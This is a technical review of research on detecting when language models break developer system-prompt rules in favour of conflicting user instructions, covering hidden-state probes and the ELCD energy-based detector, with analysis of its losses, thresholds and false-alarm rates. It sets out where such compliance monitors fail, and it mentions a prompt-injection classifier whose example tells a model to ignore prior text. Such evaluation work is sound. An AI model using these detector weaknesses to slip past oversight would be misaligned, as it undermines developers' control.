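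Zeng had probed conflicts between two roles on Llama-3.1-8B a year earlier, with 120,000 prompts and three possible outcomes (the answer follows the first role, the second role or neither). The AUROC was above 0.89 in every setting, but it is hard to interpret because Zeng gives no metadata baseline. The AUROC pools all three outcomes, so a predictor can score well just by giving common outcomes a higher probability. If one outcome made up 80% of the answers and the others 10% each, a predictor that gave those same percentages for every prompt would score 0.85.

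The choice of baseline changed the conclusion even more in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal trained Llama-3.1-8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and never stated the ban in a prompt. A probe on the last prompt token predicted which of the five the model would leave out of each of 100 new dishes. Its best accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 65.0% for always guessing the more common outcome overall and 77.4% for doing so separately for each ingredient. The second baseline is higher because the model left out heavy cream 94% of the time but garlic only 19%.

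Nearly all of the remaining 6.4 points came from soy sauce and sugar, the two ingredients whose use depends most on the dish. Agarwal points out that a Scandinavian salmon recipe would contain no soy sauce with or without a ban, so the probe may have detected the cuisine rather than the ban. The model's own answers about which ingredients it would use predicted its recipes better than any probe did, at 87.8%.

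### From one kind of conflict to another

Balp-Straffon and colleagues repeated their probing on Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to follow the user, and on gpt-oss-20b, which tends to follow the system prompt. They also trained probes on one category of constraint and tested them on others.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Token whose state gave it | last of the prompt | last of the answer | first of the answer |
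| Metadata baseline | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trained and tested within a category (mean) | not reported | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Tested on a different category (mean) | not reported | 0.50 | 0.56 |

On average, a probe trained on one category did not work on another in Qwen2.5-7B and worked only slightly better in gpt-oss-20b. Scores for individual combinations of training and test categories ranged from 0.39 to 0.67. This agrees with Heo and colleagues' finding for single instructions and suggests that a detector may fail on constraints absent from its training data.

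Probes also score surprisingly low within a single category. On Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on all categories together reached 0.95, but probes trained and tested on a single category averaged 0.68. Smaller training sets could explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that the model follows the system prompt more often in some categories than in others, so a probe trained on all of them can score higher by distinguishing the categories, an advantage that largely disappears within a single category.

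Probes also failed to carry over between some positions in the text. A probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the system prompt scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at other positions, and probes trained at other positions did equally badly at the end of the system prompt. Probes kept high scores when tested at the position they were trained on. If that includes the end of the system prompt, the high score there can only reflect the system prompt's constraint and wording, because the model has not yet read the user's message. This would again suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which constraint the developer chose.

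### Different directions, similar accuracy

If hidden states contained one clear signal of who wins, different ways of fitting a probe should find roughly the same direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried three. Let $\mu_+$ be the average state before answers that followed the system prompt, $\mu_-$ the average before answers that followed the user, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in a state vary together within each group. The first two directions are

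$$\theta_1 = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad \theta_2 = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The first points from one average to the other. The second gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as differences between topics. The third is an ordinary logistic regression. On Llama-3.1-8B, their best balanced accuracies were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92.

Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average absolute similarity between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ was 0.022. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give about 0.012, so these two probes have almost nothing in common. The second and third directions were closer, at 0.296. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the probes as equally accurate. This overstates the accuracy of the first, but the other two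 both score above 0.9 even though their directions also differ considerably.

A vector of thousands of numbers can separate two groups in many ways, so a detector can work on data like its training data without finding the true direction. But the weights of a successful probe don't show where or how the model settles a conflict.

To test whether the directions affect the outcome, the researchers added them to the hidden states while Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers. They used four of the 41 pairs and excluded broken output such as endless repetition. Without an added direction, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of answers. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one per pair, raised this to 53.0%. The direction $\theta_2$, which separated the outcomes best, raised it only to 15.6%. So $\theta_2$ correlates with the model's decision but has little influence on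 it. A detector can still use $\theta_2$ as long as that correlation holds.

### How good the labels are

All these accuracies measure agreement with a verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues inspected answers to their conflicts, with special attention to borderline scores, refusals and answers that comment on the contradictory instructions, and revised 19 of their 41 verifiers as a result. Some changes dealt with the difference between using a word and mentioning it. If a rule forbids "however", a model that explains that it won't write "however" has not really broken the rule, but a word search would count it as a violation.

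After the revisions, the audit found no severe verifier errors on the ordinary answers, but the steering experiment exposed another in the tense verifier. This verifier mainly counts past-tense verbs and treats their absence as present tense. When the researchers steered the model away from the past tense, it answered a question about saving money with "You will not be able to find any practical ways", and the verifier counted this future-tense answer as following the present-tense rule.

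Errors of this kind are hard to notice from accuracy figures. A probe is trained and tested on labels from the same verifier, so it can score perfectly while reproducing a systematic mistake. Nearly half of these verifiers needed changes, which is a reason for caution about any detector trained on rule-based labels, including ELCD, although Ma and colleagues also checked a random sample of their labels by hand.

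The probing data are also cleaner than real traffic. Balp-Straffon and colleagues left out answers that followed neither of the conflicting instructions. For constraints that are a matter of degree, such as a formal tone, they preferred thresholds that few answers came close to. Both choices make sense for studying how models resolve conflicts, but a drift detector also has to handle borderline answers and answers that follow neither instruction.

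### Before and after the answer

A hidden state from the last prompt token can only be used to predict how the model will respond. It is a fixed function of the prompt, so it contains no information that the prompt lacks. It can still be useful, because the model has already computed much of what determines its response, which an outside observer would have to reconstruct from the text. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on this state predicted with an AUROC of 0.88 whether the model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

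The probe's success on conflicts may come partly from reading off the word that the model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the last prompt token's state is one linear step away from the scores for the first token of the answer. When the choice is between JSON and plain English, or between opening with "Hello" and opening with "Greetings", that first token practically determines which one the model produces. Only a comparison with the model's own next-token probabilities could show whether the probe finds anything more, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues do not make one.

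Random token sampling also limits how accurately compliance can be predicted before the model answers. If the same prompt leads to JSON in seven runs out of ten, a prediction from the prompt can be right at most 70% of the time on average. A check on the finished answer doesn't have this limit, because the tokens have already been chosen.

Once a model has answered, its hidden states partly encode the text of the answer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a study of detecting made-up facts, relies on this to classify one token at a time. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* treats the text as contamination and therefore avoids states from the answer.

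The best scores for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b come from hidden states within the answer, but the metadata baseline uses only the prompt. Their margins over the baseline, 20 and 16 points, therefore reflect both the use of hidden states and access to some or all of the answer. The 17-point margin on Llama-3.1-8B does not have this problem.

The answer's form alone does not show who asked for it, so a probe that succeeds in both directions of the test must also draw on the prompt. But any model that reads the whole conversation could relate the answer to the prompt, whether or not it wrote the answer. This happened in the companion paper by Heo and colleagues, where probes scored 0.72 to 0.79 on the easy test with states from models that were reading GPT-4's text and had not disobeyed anything themselves.

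A high score after generation is therefore poor evidence that a model "knows" it has broken a rule. Better evidence would be a signal that appears when the model has broken the rule itself but not when it reads the same answer from another source, and neither team looked for such a signal.

Hidden states don't always retain the answer's text in a form that probes can use. In the first experiment by Heo and colleagues, probes on the answer's final token did no better than probes on the prompt, even though a keyword search of the finished answer would have shown whether the model complied in most cases. ELCD joins the final token's state to the average of all the answer's states, so it also depends on how well those states retain the text.

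## How ELCD turns an answer into a score

ELCD reduces a finished conversation to one number, its energy, and flags the answer when the energy exceeds a threshold. Ma and colleagues compute the energy by summarising the answer's hidden states in a single vector and passing it through a small network. They train the network to give drifting answers higher energies than compliant ones.

### From the conversation to one vector

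The model computes a hidden state for every token while it writes, so an application with access to these states can save them during generation. Otherwise, the application can join the system prompt, the user message and the answer, and run the model once more over the whole text. Every token is already known in this rerun, so the model can process them all at once, and the states should match the original ones apart from rounding. For models that do not support separate system and user messages, Ma and colleagues join the two instructions into a single prompt.

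ELCD then finds where the answer starts by tokenizing the conversation with and without the answer and comparing the two lists of tokens from the left. It does this instead of searching for a specific marker between messages because the markers differ between model families. If the prompt alone has 140 tokens and the full conversation has 200, the lists match through token 140 and the answer starts at token 141. The method works with any template, as long as the prompt is split into the same tokens whether or not an answer follows it.

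ELCD discards the states of the 140 prompt tokens because a long prompt would otherwise dominate the average. The network therefore receives no states from the system prompt. Information about the developer's rule can reach it only if the language model's attention has carried that information into the states of the answer tokens.

ELCD keeps only the answer's last-layer states, which Ma and colleagues expect to hold the most abstract information about meaning. Two recent papers on detecting made-up facts use earlier layers. *PARALLAX* (2026), which compares detection methods, takes states from 60% to 85% of the way through the model. *DRIFT* (2026), whose name is unrelated to response drift, uses a single intermediate layer. The model converts its last-layer states directly into scores for the next token, so information that does not help predict that token may be fainter in them. Ma and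 colleagues do not compare layers, so their results cannot show whether the last one is best for detecting drift.

Let the answer run from token $a$ to the final token $L$. ELCD's vector is

$$v = \left[\, h_L \;;\; \frac{1}{L-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{L} h_t \,\right],$$

where the semicolon means that the two parts stand one after the other. If hidden states had only two numbers, a three-token answer with the states (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4) would have a mean of (2, 2) and a joined vector of (2, 4, 2, 2). For Llama-2-7B the joined vector has 8,192 numbers, however long the answer is.

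The mean gives every token the same weight, so a single stray digit in a 300-token answer contributes one three-hundredth of the mean, although that digit is enough to break a "no digits" rule. Attention can also carry traces of the digit into later tokens, including the last one. Ma and colleagues include the final token's state partly to catch answers that drift only near the end. But the model computes that state to predict the next token, so it may no longer reflect a digit from the first sentence.

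Rebuilding ELCD also requires knowing which token counts as final. Chat templates often add a marker that closes the answer, and Ma and colleagues do not specify whether $h_L$ belongs to this marker or to the answer's last word.

### From the vector to an energy

The network has four layers, which shrink the vector to 256 numbers, then 128, then 64, then two. Between layers, it replaces every negative number with zero. Without this step, the four layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. During training only, it sets a random 20% of the input numbers to zero, a technique called dropout that reduces the network's reliance on a few of them. With Llama-2-7B, the network has about 2.1 million parameters, nearly all in its first layer, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on one hidden state of the same model.

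The last two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are called logits. ELCD combines them into the energy:

$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}\right).$$

Suppose a compliant answer produces the logits (1.0, 0.5). The sum in the brackets is 2.72 + 1.65 = 4.37, its natural logarithm is 1.47, and the energy is −1.47. A drifting answer with the logits (0.5, 0) has a sum of 2.65 and an energy of −0.97, which is higher, as it should be.

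The energy is below minus the larger logit by at most 0.69, so an answer gets a high energy only if both logits are low. Swapping the logits leaves the energy unchanged, so they don't stand for compliance and drift as they would in an ordinary classifier with two outputs. A network with a single output could do nearly the same job.

The formula makes more sense in its original setting, where each logit stands for a class. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) calculated an energy this way from an image classifier's logits in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) used it to recognise images unlike those a classifier was trained on in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Researchers have since applied the idea to text. For example, *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) treats logits as energies to rank a language model's written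 reasoning.

### The training data

Ma and colleagues built their training data from eight pairs of constraints:

| Family | One constraint | The other constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English only | French only |
| Digits | no digits | at least three digits |
| Output format | JSON with the keys "answer" and "reasoning", no other text | plain prose, no JSON |
| List | exactly five numbered items | a single paragraph with no list or line breaks |
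| Quotation marks | at least one phrase in double quotes | no quotation marks |
| Sentence count | exactly 10 sentences | at least five sentences |
| Word count | at least 300 words | fewer than 50 words |
| Case | English in all capitals | English in all lowercase |

Each of the 8 pairs appears in both directions, with 100 conflict examples and 100 normal examples per direction, for a total of 3,200. Each example also has a task, such as explaining Newton's first law or giving travel advice for Kyoto.

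The two directions make the problem usefully harder, because a network that merely recognised French would fail. The normal examples, which have empty user messages, make it easier because they always get the compliant label.

A rule-based verifier produced the labels by checking each of the backbone's answers against the system constraint. Ma and colleagues checked some labels by hand but don't report how many they checked or how many were wrong, so the error rate is unknown. They also don't report how many of the 1,600 conflict examples ended in drift. That number presumably differs between backbones, since some models yield to users more often than others.

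The verifier does not run once ELCD is in use, but ELCD can still learn the verifier's mistakes from the training labels. If the verifier counted the full stops in "e.g." as sentence endings, it would label some ten-sentence answers as violations, and training would raise the energies of those answers. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that ELCD "cannot inherit rule-based decisions at test time" is therefore true only in the sense that the verifier no longer runs.

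Ma and colleagues used 70% of the examples for training, 10% for validation (choosing between versions of the network and setting the threshold) and 20% for the final test, which works out to 2,240, 320 and 640 examples. With Llama-2-7B, the network has almost a thousand parameters for every training example, so it could memorise much of the training set, and low error there would be little evidence that it works on new examples.

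### Learning from pairs of answers

During training, the software takes 64 examples at a time and randomly pairs compliant answers with drifting ones. For each pair it computes the margin ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; m + E_{\text{compliant}} - E_{\text{drift}}\right).$$

The margin $m$ is 1 in the main experiments, so the loss is zero when the drifting answer's energy is at least 1 higher than the compliant answer's. Otherwise, the loss equals the shortfall, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. This is a standard loss for training energies, and the course notes *Training latent variable Energy-Based Models (EBMs)* give the same formula.

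The two answers from the earlier example are in the right order, but their energies differ by only 0.50, so the loss is 1 − 1.47 + 0.97 = 0.50. If the network gave the compliant answer the logits (2.0, 1.0), its energy would fall to −2.31, the gap would grow to 1.34, and the loss would be zero. The table also includes a pair in the wrong order.

| Compliant answer's energy | Drifting answer's energy | Gap | Loss with a margin of 1 |
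|---|---|---|---|
| −1.47 | −0.97 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2.31 | −0.97 | 1.34 | 0 |
| −0.97 | −1.47 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

The two answers in a pair don't need to have anything else in common. A JSON object about photosynthesis might be paired with an overlong reply about Kyoto. Over many pairs, the network has to put answers from all eight families on one scale, with every drifting answer above every compliant one.

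Ma and colleagues train the network for 20 passes through the data and keep the version that orders the largest share of validation pairs correctly. This share equals the AUROC when it is computed over all possible pairs.

### Comparison with cross-entropy

Most classifiers learn from one answer at a time. *PARALLAX* and *DRIFT* both train their networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for this purpose. A network with two logits first converts them into a probability of drift $p$, here with $z_2$ standing for drift:

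$$p = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

For a drifting answer ($y = 1$), the cross-entropy loss is 0.51 when $p$ is 60%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. It keeps falling as confidence in the right label grows, whereas the ranking loss stops falling once the gap between the two answers' scores reaches the margin.

The worked example shows that the two losses use different information. A cross-entropy classifier would give the logits (1.0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) the same probability of drift, 38%, because that probability depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 0.5 in both cases. ELCD gives them different energies because the energy depends on how high the logits are overall.

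Ma and colleagues argue that drifting answers can be fluent and relevant, which would make an ordinary classification boundary unstable, and that ranking handles this better. Ranking theory gives little support for the claim that ranking is better. According to *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, an ideal score for two classes orders examples by their probability of belonging to one of them. An ideal cross-entropy classifier estimates that probability, so it would produce the same order. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal, but *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) shows that a classifier with close to the ideal loss also ranks examples close to ideally, for a class of losses that includes cross-entropy.

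With 2,240 training examples, ranking might still work better in practice than cross-entropy. Training the same network on the same vectors with cross-entropy would test this, but Ma and colleagues do not report doing so. It is therefore unclear from their results how much of ELCD's performance comes from the ranking loss and how much from the hidden states.

### Why the energy needs a separate threshold

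The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two energies. Adding 100 to every energy would turn −1.47 and −0.97 into 98.53 and 99.03 but leave the loss at 0.50. Training therefore provides no natural cut-off for flagging an answer. A cross-entropy classifier has a default cut-off, since it can flag an answer when drift is more likely than not.

Liu and colleagues tried a ranking loss with a single margin, the same kind that ELCD uses. They found that the difference between the energies could be stable while the energies themselves "do not stabilize". They switched to a loss with two fixed levels:

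$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Liu}} = \max(0,\, E_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{out}})^2.$$

The loss that Liu and colleagues adopted pushes the energies of familiar images below $m_{\text{in}}$ and those of unfamiliar ones above $m_{\text{out}}$, so the values have a fixed meaning. ELCD uses their energy formula with the kind of loss they abandoned, which does not fix the values in this way. A threshold that suits one trained copy of ELCD may therefore be useless for another, even with the same backbone and data.

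By default, Ma and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest F1 score on the validation set. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of violations caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For the ten invented answers to the photosynthesis request, four of which drifted, a threshold of 0.30 gives an F1 of 0.73, 0.60 gives 0.75, and 0.80 gives 0.67, so the threshold under this method would be 0.60. But F1 depends on how common drift is. If only 1% of answers drifted and the error rates stayed the same, the F1 at 0.60 would drop to 0.08, and a threshold of 0.80 would be far better. A developer should therefore set the threshold on a sample in which drift is about as common as in the live service.

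*A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the same ranking function can classify well or badly depending on the threshold. Besides using F1, ELCD can aim for a high catch rate or set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores of normal answers. A classifier trained with cross-entropy would also need a carefully chosen threshold in a service where drift is rare or where one kind of error does more harm than the other.

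### Whether low energy means high probability

Ma and colleagues interpret the energy as a measure of probability. They describe compliant answers as occupying a high-probability region and drifting ones as being in a "low-probability, high-energy state". The idea comes from a formula that turns energies into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If a network's energies fitted its data this way, the lower an input's energy, the more common that kind of input would be.

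Liu and colleagues had some grounds for this interpretation. They argued that cross-entropy training, which their classifiers used, lowers the energy of the training images as it raises the logit of the correct class. In one example, a classifier trained on photos of objects and animals was almost equally confident about a familiar image (1.0) and an unfamiliar one from a set of house numbers (0.99), but the images' energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and counted the unfamiliar images that passed too. Across six test sets, an average of 51% passed when the score was the classifier's confidence and 33% when it was the energy. With a classifier trained on 100 classes instead of 10, the improvement was smaller, from 80% to 74%.

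Even for these classifiers, the link between energy and probability is only a tendency. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adding the same number to all the logits for an image changes its energy but not its class probabilities. Cross-entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so it cannot determine the energy. They therefore added a second training objective that fits the density itself, using samples they drew from the model during training.

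ELCD's training uses a ranking loss that only requires compliant answers to have lower energy than drifting ones. It has no cross-entropy or density objective, so a common kind of compliant answer can have a higher energy than a rare kind without penalty. Training also raises the energies of drifting answers, however common they are in the training data.

The shape of the network is another problem for interpreting the energy as a probability density. With Llama-2-7B, the network's first layer turns 8,192 numbers into 256, so the input vector can change in at least 7,936 independent directions without affecting the energy. A density based on this energy would make every position along those directions equally likely, and real hidden states are very unlikely to be spread out like that.

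As evidence for their interpretation, Ma and colleagues report that during training, compliant answers had energies between about −6 and −3 and drifting answers between about −2 and +2. They call the space between the two ranges a "spectral gap". The gap is about 1 wide, the same as the margin that the loss imposes. It shows that the training worked on those examples, but not that compliant and drifting answers were separate beforehand.

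The word "energy" is still defensible in a weaker sense. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) uses it for any score that is low when two things are compatible, such as an image and a label. The tutorial describes energies as "uncalibrated (i.e. measured in arbitrary units)" and recommends avoiding probabilities when an application does not need them. ELCD's energy fits this description, where the two things are the system constraint and the answer.

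The distinction matters when an answer is unlike anything in the training data. A true density of compliant answers would give such an answer a low probability and therefore a high energy, so the detector would flag it. ELCD's ranking loss doesn't determine the energy of such an answer, so a garbled reply that breaks the developer's rule could get a lower energy than any compliant answer.

### The choice of margin

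Ma and colleagues varied the margin on two of their five backbones. All values are percentages. Higher PR-AUC and lower FPR95 are better.

| Backbone and measure | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 | Margin 1.2 | Margin 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PR-AUC | 85.74 | 99.67 | 88.62 | 79.33 |
| Llama-2-7B, FPR95 | 21.87 | 15.70 | 20.37 | 25.70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, PR-AUC | 92.11 | 99.27 | 97.66 | 91.90 |
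| Qwen2.5-1.5B, FPR95 | 18.59 | 6.45 | 8.41 | 21.13 |

They conclude that a moderate margin works best because it separates the two groups without penalising borderline answers too heavily. The formulas suggest a different expectation, although what follows is an analysis of the method and not a result that anyone has reported. If a network trained with a margin of 1.0 multiplied all its energies by 1.5, every gap would grow by the same factor, and its loss under a margin of 1.5 would be

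$$\max(0,\; 1.5 + 1.5E_{\text{compliant}} - 1.5E_{\text{drift}}) = 1.5\,\max(0,\; 1 + E_{\text{compliant}} - E_{\text{drift}}).$$

The margin should make little difference. The new loss is the old one multiplied by 1.5, so a network that was best for one margin would be best for the other after its energies are rescaled. Rescaling would not change the order of the answers, so PR-AUC and FPR95, which depend only on that order, would stay the same. ELCD's network can rescale its energies by enlarging the weights in its last layer. This rescaling is approximate in general and almost exact when one logit is so low that it barely contributes to the energy.

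A margin has more effect when training also penalizes large weights. In lecture slides, LeCun (2005) combines a margin with a penalty that keeps the weights as small as possible, so a network cannot widen its gaps by enlarging its weights without increasing the penalty. Ma and colleagues mention no such penalty.

Limited training could make the margin matter, but it is hard to see how it would lower PR-AUC on Llama-2-7B by 11 points. With 2,240 examples in batches of 64, 20 passes give only 700 updates, and a network may need more updates to reach a larger margin. But as long as a pair falls short of the margin, the size of the margin has no effect on the update. Two runs from the same random seed, with margins of 1.0 and 1.2, would therefore be identical until the first pair reached a gap of 1.0.

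Chance is one possible explanation. Training starts from random parameters and pairs the answers at random, so two runs with the same settings can give different results. Ma and colleagues report results for one random seed, 42, and don't report how much results vary between runs. A margin of 1.0 did best on both backbones, which is some evidence of a real effect, but establishing it would take five or ten seeds per margin.

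ELCD's main results on the held-out test set are those for a margin of 1.0. Ma and colleagues don't say whether they chose 1.0 before seeing how the other margins performed on that set. If they chose it because it did best there, the main results are somewhat too favourable.

### The final state, the mean, or both

A second comparison on the same two backbones tested each half of the vector on its own:

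| Input to the network | Llama-2-7B, PR-AUC | Llama-2-7B, FPR95 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, PR-AUC | Qwen2.5-1.5B, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the answer's states | 91.33 | 19.34 | 89.38 | 27.21 |
| Final token's state | 92.37 | 19.06 | 85.27 | 34.36 |
| Both, joined | 99.67 | 15.70 | 99.27 | 6.45 |

Joining the mean and the final state gave the best result on both backbones, but it helped much more on Qwen2.5-1.5B. There it cut the false-positive rate from 27.21% with the mean alone to 6.45%, while on Llama-2-7B the rate fell by less than four points from the better single input. Neither input is clearly better by itself, since the mean did better on Qwen2.5-1.5B and the final state did very slightly better on Llama-2-7B.

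Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information, since the mean covers the whole answer and the final state reflects the model's last decision. This is plausible, but the joined vector is also twice as long, which nearly doubles the network's parameter count. A fairer comparison would join the mean to another vector of the same length, such as the state of the answer's first token. It would also need several seeds, because changing the margin moved Llama-2-7B's PR-AUC by more than joining the two vectors did.

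## How many violations ELCD catches, and at what cost in false alarms

The main test of ELCD uses the 20% of examples that Ma and colleagues set aside. These examples come from the same eight families of constraints as the training data, so the results apply only to familiar constraint types. The paper reports PR-AUC and FPR95 for each of the five backbones.

### PR-AUC and FPR95

Both measures depend only on the order in which a detector ranks the answers. In the earlier example of ten answers to the photosynthesis request, four answers drifted (A, B, D and G). Going down the list from the highest score gives:

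| Drifting answer reached | Answers flagged so far | Flags that are correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| D | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| G | 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is commonly calculated by averaging the precision at each drifting answer, which gives 83% here. A detector that ranked the answers at random would score about 40%, the share of answers that drifted, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

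FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of violations. In the same example, it is 50%. With only four drifting answers, reaching 95% means catching all four, and the threshold that does this also flags three of the six compliant answers. Random ordering would give an FPR95 of about 95%.

A detector can do well on PR-AUC and badly on FPR95. Suppose that 100 answers drift and 100 comply, and a detector ranks 94 of the drifting answers at the top and the other six at the bottom. Its PR-AUC is about 97%, but its FPR95 is 100%, because it has to flag every compliant answer before it reaches the 95th violation. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the hardest violations to detect, which matter most to a developer who wants to miss very few.

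### Results on familiar constraint types

All values in the table are percentages. The best baseline is the best of five existing detectors that Ma and colleagues ran on the same data.

| Backbone | ELCD, PR-AUC | Best baseline, PR-AUC | ELCD, FPR95 | Best baseline, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.83 | 82.61 (Prompt-Guard) | 2.67 | 90.54 (Known-answer) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.14 | 89.80 (Attention Tracker) | 5.27 | 56.14 (Attention Tracker) |
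| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.27 | 73.97 (Attention Tracker) | 6.45 | 92.39 (Attention Tracker) |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.67 | 79.79 (Known-answer) | 15.70 | 87.20 (Attention Tracker) |
| Phi-3-mini | 99.46 | 89.33 (Protect AI) | 35.11 | 90.04 (LLM-based) |

ELCD beats the best baseline in all ten comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Its PR-AUC is above 99% on every backbone, but its FPR95 varies by a factor of 13. It wrongly flags about one compliant answer in 37 on Mistral-7B and more than one in three on Phi-3. Ma and colleagues conclude that ELCD reduces false positives "to practical levels", which is hard to accept for Phi-3. Backbone size doesn't explain the variation, since ELCD does better on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, than on Llama-2-7B.

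On Llama-2-7B, ELCD's PR-AUC is about 30 percentage points higher than the average of the five baselines (69.67%) and just under 20 points higher than the best baseline. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as the improvement.

### What the baselines measure

Most of the baselines are designed to detect prompt injection, not broken constraints. Two of them classify the prompt and never receive the answer. ProtectAI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* is a small text classifier whose usage example is a prompt that tells the model to ignore all previous text and then makes a dangerous request. Meta's Prompt-Guard works similarly. Both are unlikely to flag "Respond in French only" and can't determine whether the model obeyed it.

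Known-answer detection gives the model a fixed instruction with a predetermined correct answer and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. A low probability suggests that the model is following something else in the text. The method therefore tests whether the model can still be diverted from an instruction, using an answer unrelated to the developer's format.

*Attention Tracker* (2024) adds up the attention from the last token to the instruction in a few selected attention heads, which are parallel units within a layer. This total tends to fall during a prompt injection. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the shift as attention moving away from the user's task and towards the injected data. In ELCD's examples, the competing instruction comes openly from the user, and nothing has been injected into the user's task. Attention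 Tracker still gave the best baseline result on Qwen2.5-14B, with an FPR95 of 56.14%. No other baseline result on any backbone was below 87%.

The LLM-based baseline comes closest to ELCD's task. Ma and colleagues ask a language model a fixed safety question and use the probability that it responds "no" as the score. According to their appendix, the model receives both the conversation and the finished answer, so it could in principle compare the answer with the system prompt. But a reply in French is safe, so a question about safety may not prompt the model to check the language. Asking directly whether the answer meets the developer's constraint would test this approach better.

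ELCD also had the advantage of training on 2,240 labeled examples from the same eight families as the test. The two prompt classifiers were ready-made, and the other baselines don't learn from labeled drift. The comparison therefore shows that injection detectors are poor drift detectors, but it doesn't show that ELCD is better than other detectors with the same training. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* replaces Attention Tracker's single threshold with a trained linear classifier. A fairer comparison would have used a version of that classifier trained on ELCD's examples, or a linear probe on ELCD's own input vector.

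### When drift is rare

As with the made-up detector, the value of ELCD's flags depends on how often answers drift. If a share $\pi$ of all answers drifts, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of violations caught. Take ELCD's best result, a 2.67% false-positive rate on Mistral-7B at a 95% catch rate, and suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers drift. ELCD would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 264 of the 9,900 compliant answers. Only 95 of its 359 flags, or 26%, would be correct. The same calculation for the other backbones gives:

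| Backbone | False alarms in 10,000 answers, 1% drift | Correct flags, 1% drift | Correct flags, 10% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 264 | 26% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 522 | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 639 | 13% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,554 | 6% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3,476 | 3% | 23% |

Blocking every flagged answer would be a mistake at 1% drift, even on Mistral-7B. If a program needs a JSON object, a withheld answer is as useless to it as a broken one. Without ELCD, 100 of the 10,000 requests would fail. With it, 364 would fail, 359 because ELCD blocked the answer and five because it missed the violation. Blocking makes sense only if a violation does much more damage than a missing answer, or if drift is common.

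ELCD is much better used to select answers for a person to review. The reviewer reads 359 answers instead of 10,000 and finds 95 of the 100 violations, whereas a random sample of 359 would contain three or four. On Phi-3, the reviewer would have to read 3,571 answers to find the same 95, only about two and a half times as many violations as in a random sample of that size.

Generating a new answer for each flag takes little extra compute on Mistral-7B, since it adds only 3.6% more answers. When a good answer is wrongly flagged, its replacement would probably be good too in most cases. Regenerating works less well if the false alarms come from something in the prompt, such as the user's competing instruction, because the prompt stays the same and ELCD might flag the new answer too.

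These figures apply to a live service only if its compliant answers resemble those in the test set. The two may differ because of how Ma and colleagues built their normal examples.

### Detecting drift or detecting a second instruction

The normal examples have an empty user message, while the conflict examples contain a user constraint that competes with the system instruction. Every drifting answer therefore comes from a conversation with a competing constraint, but at least half of the compliant answers come from conversations without one. A detector could score well on this test by detecting the constraint, without detecting whether the model drifted.

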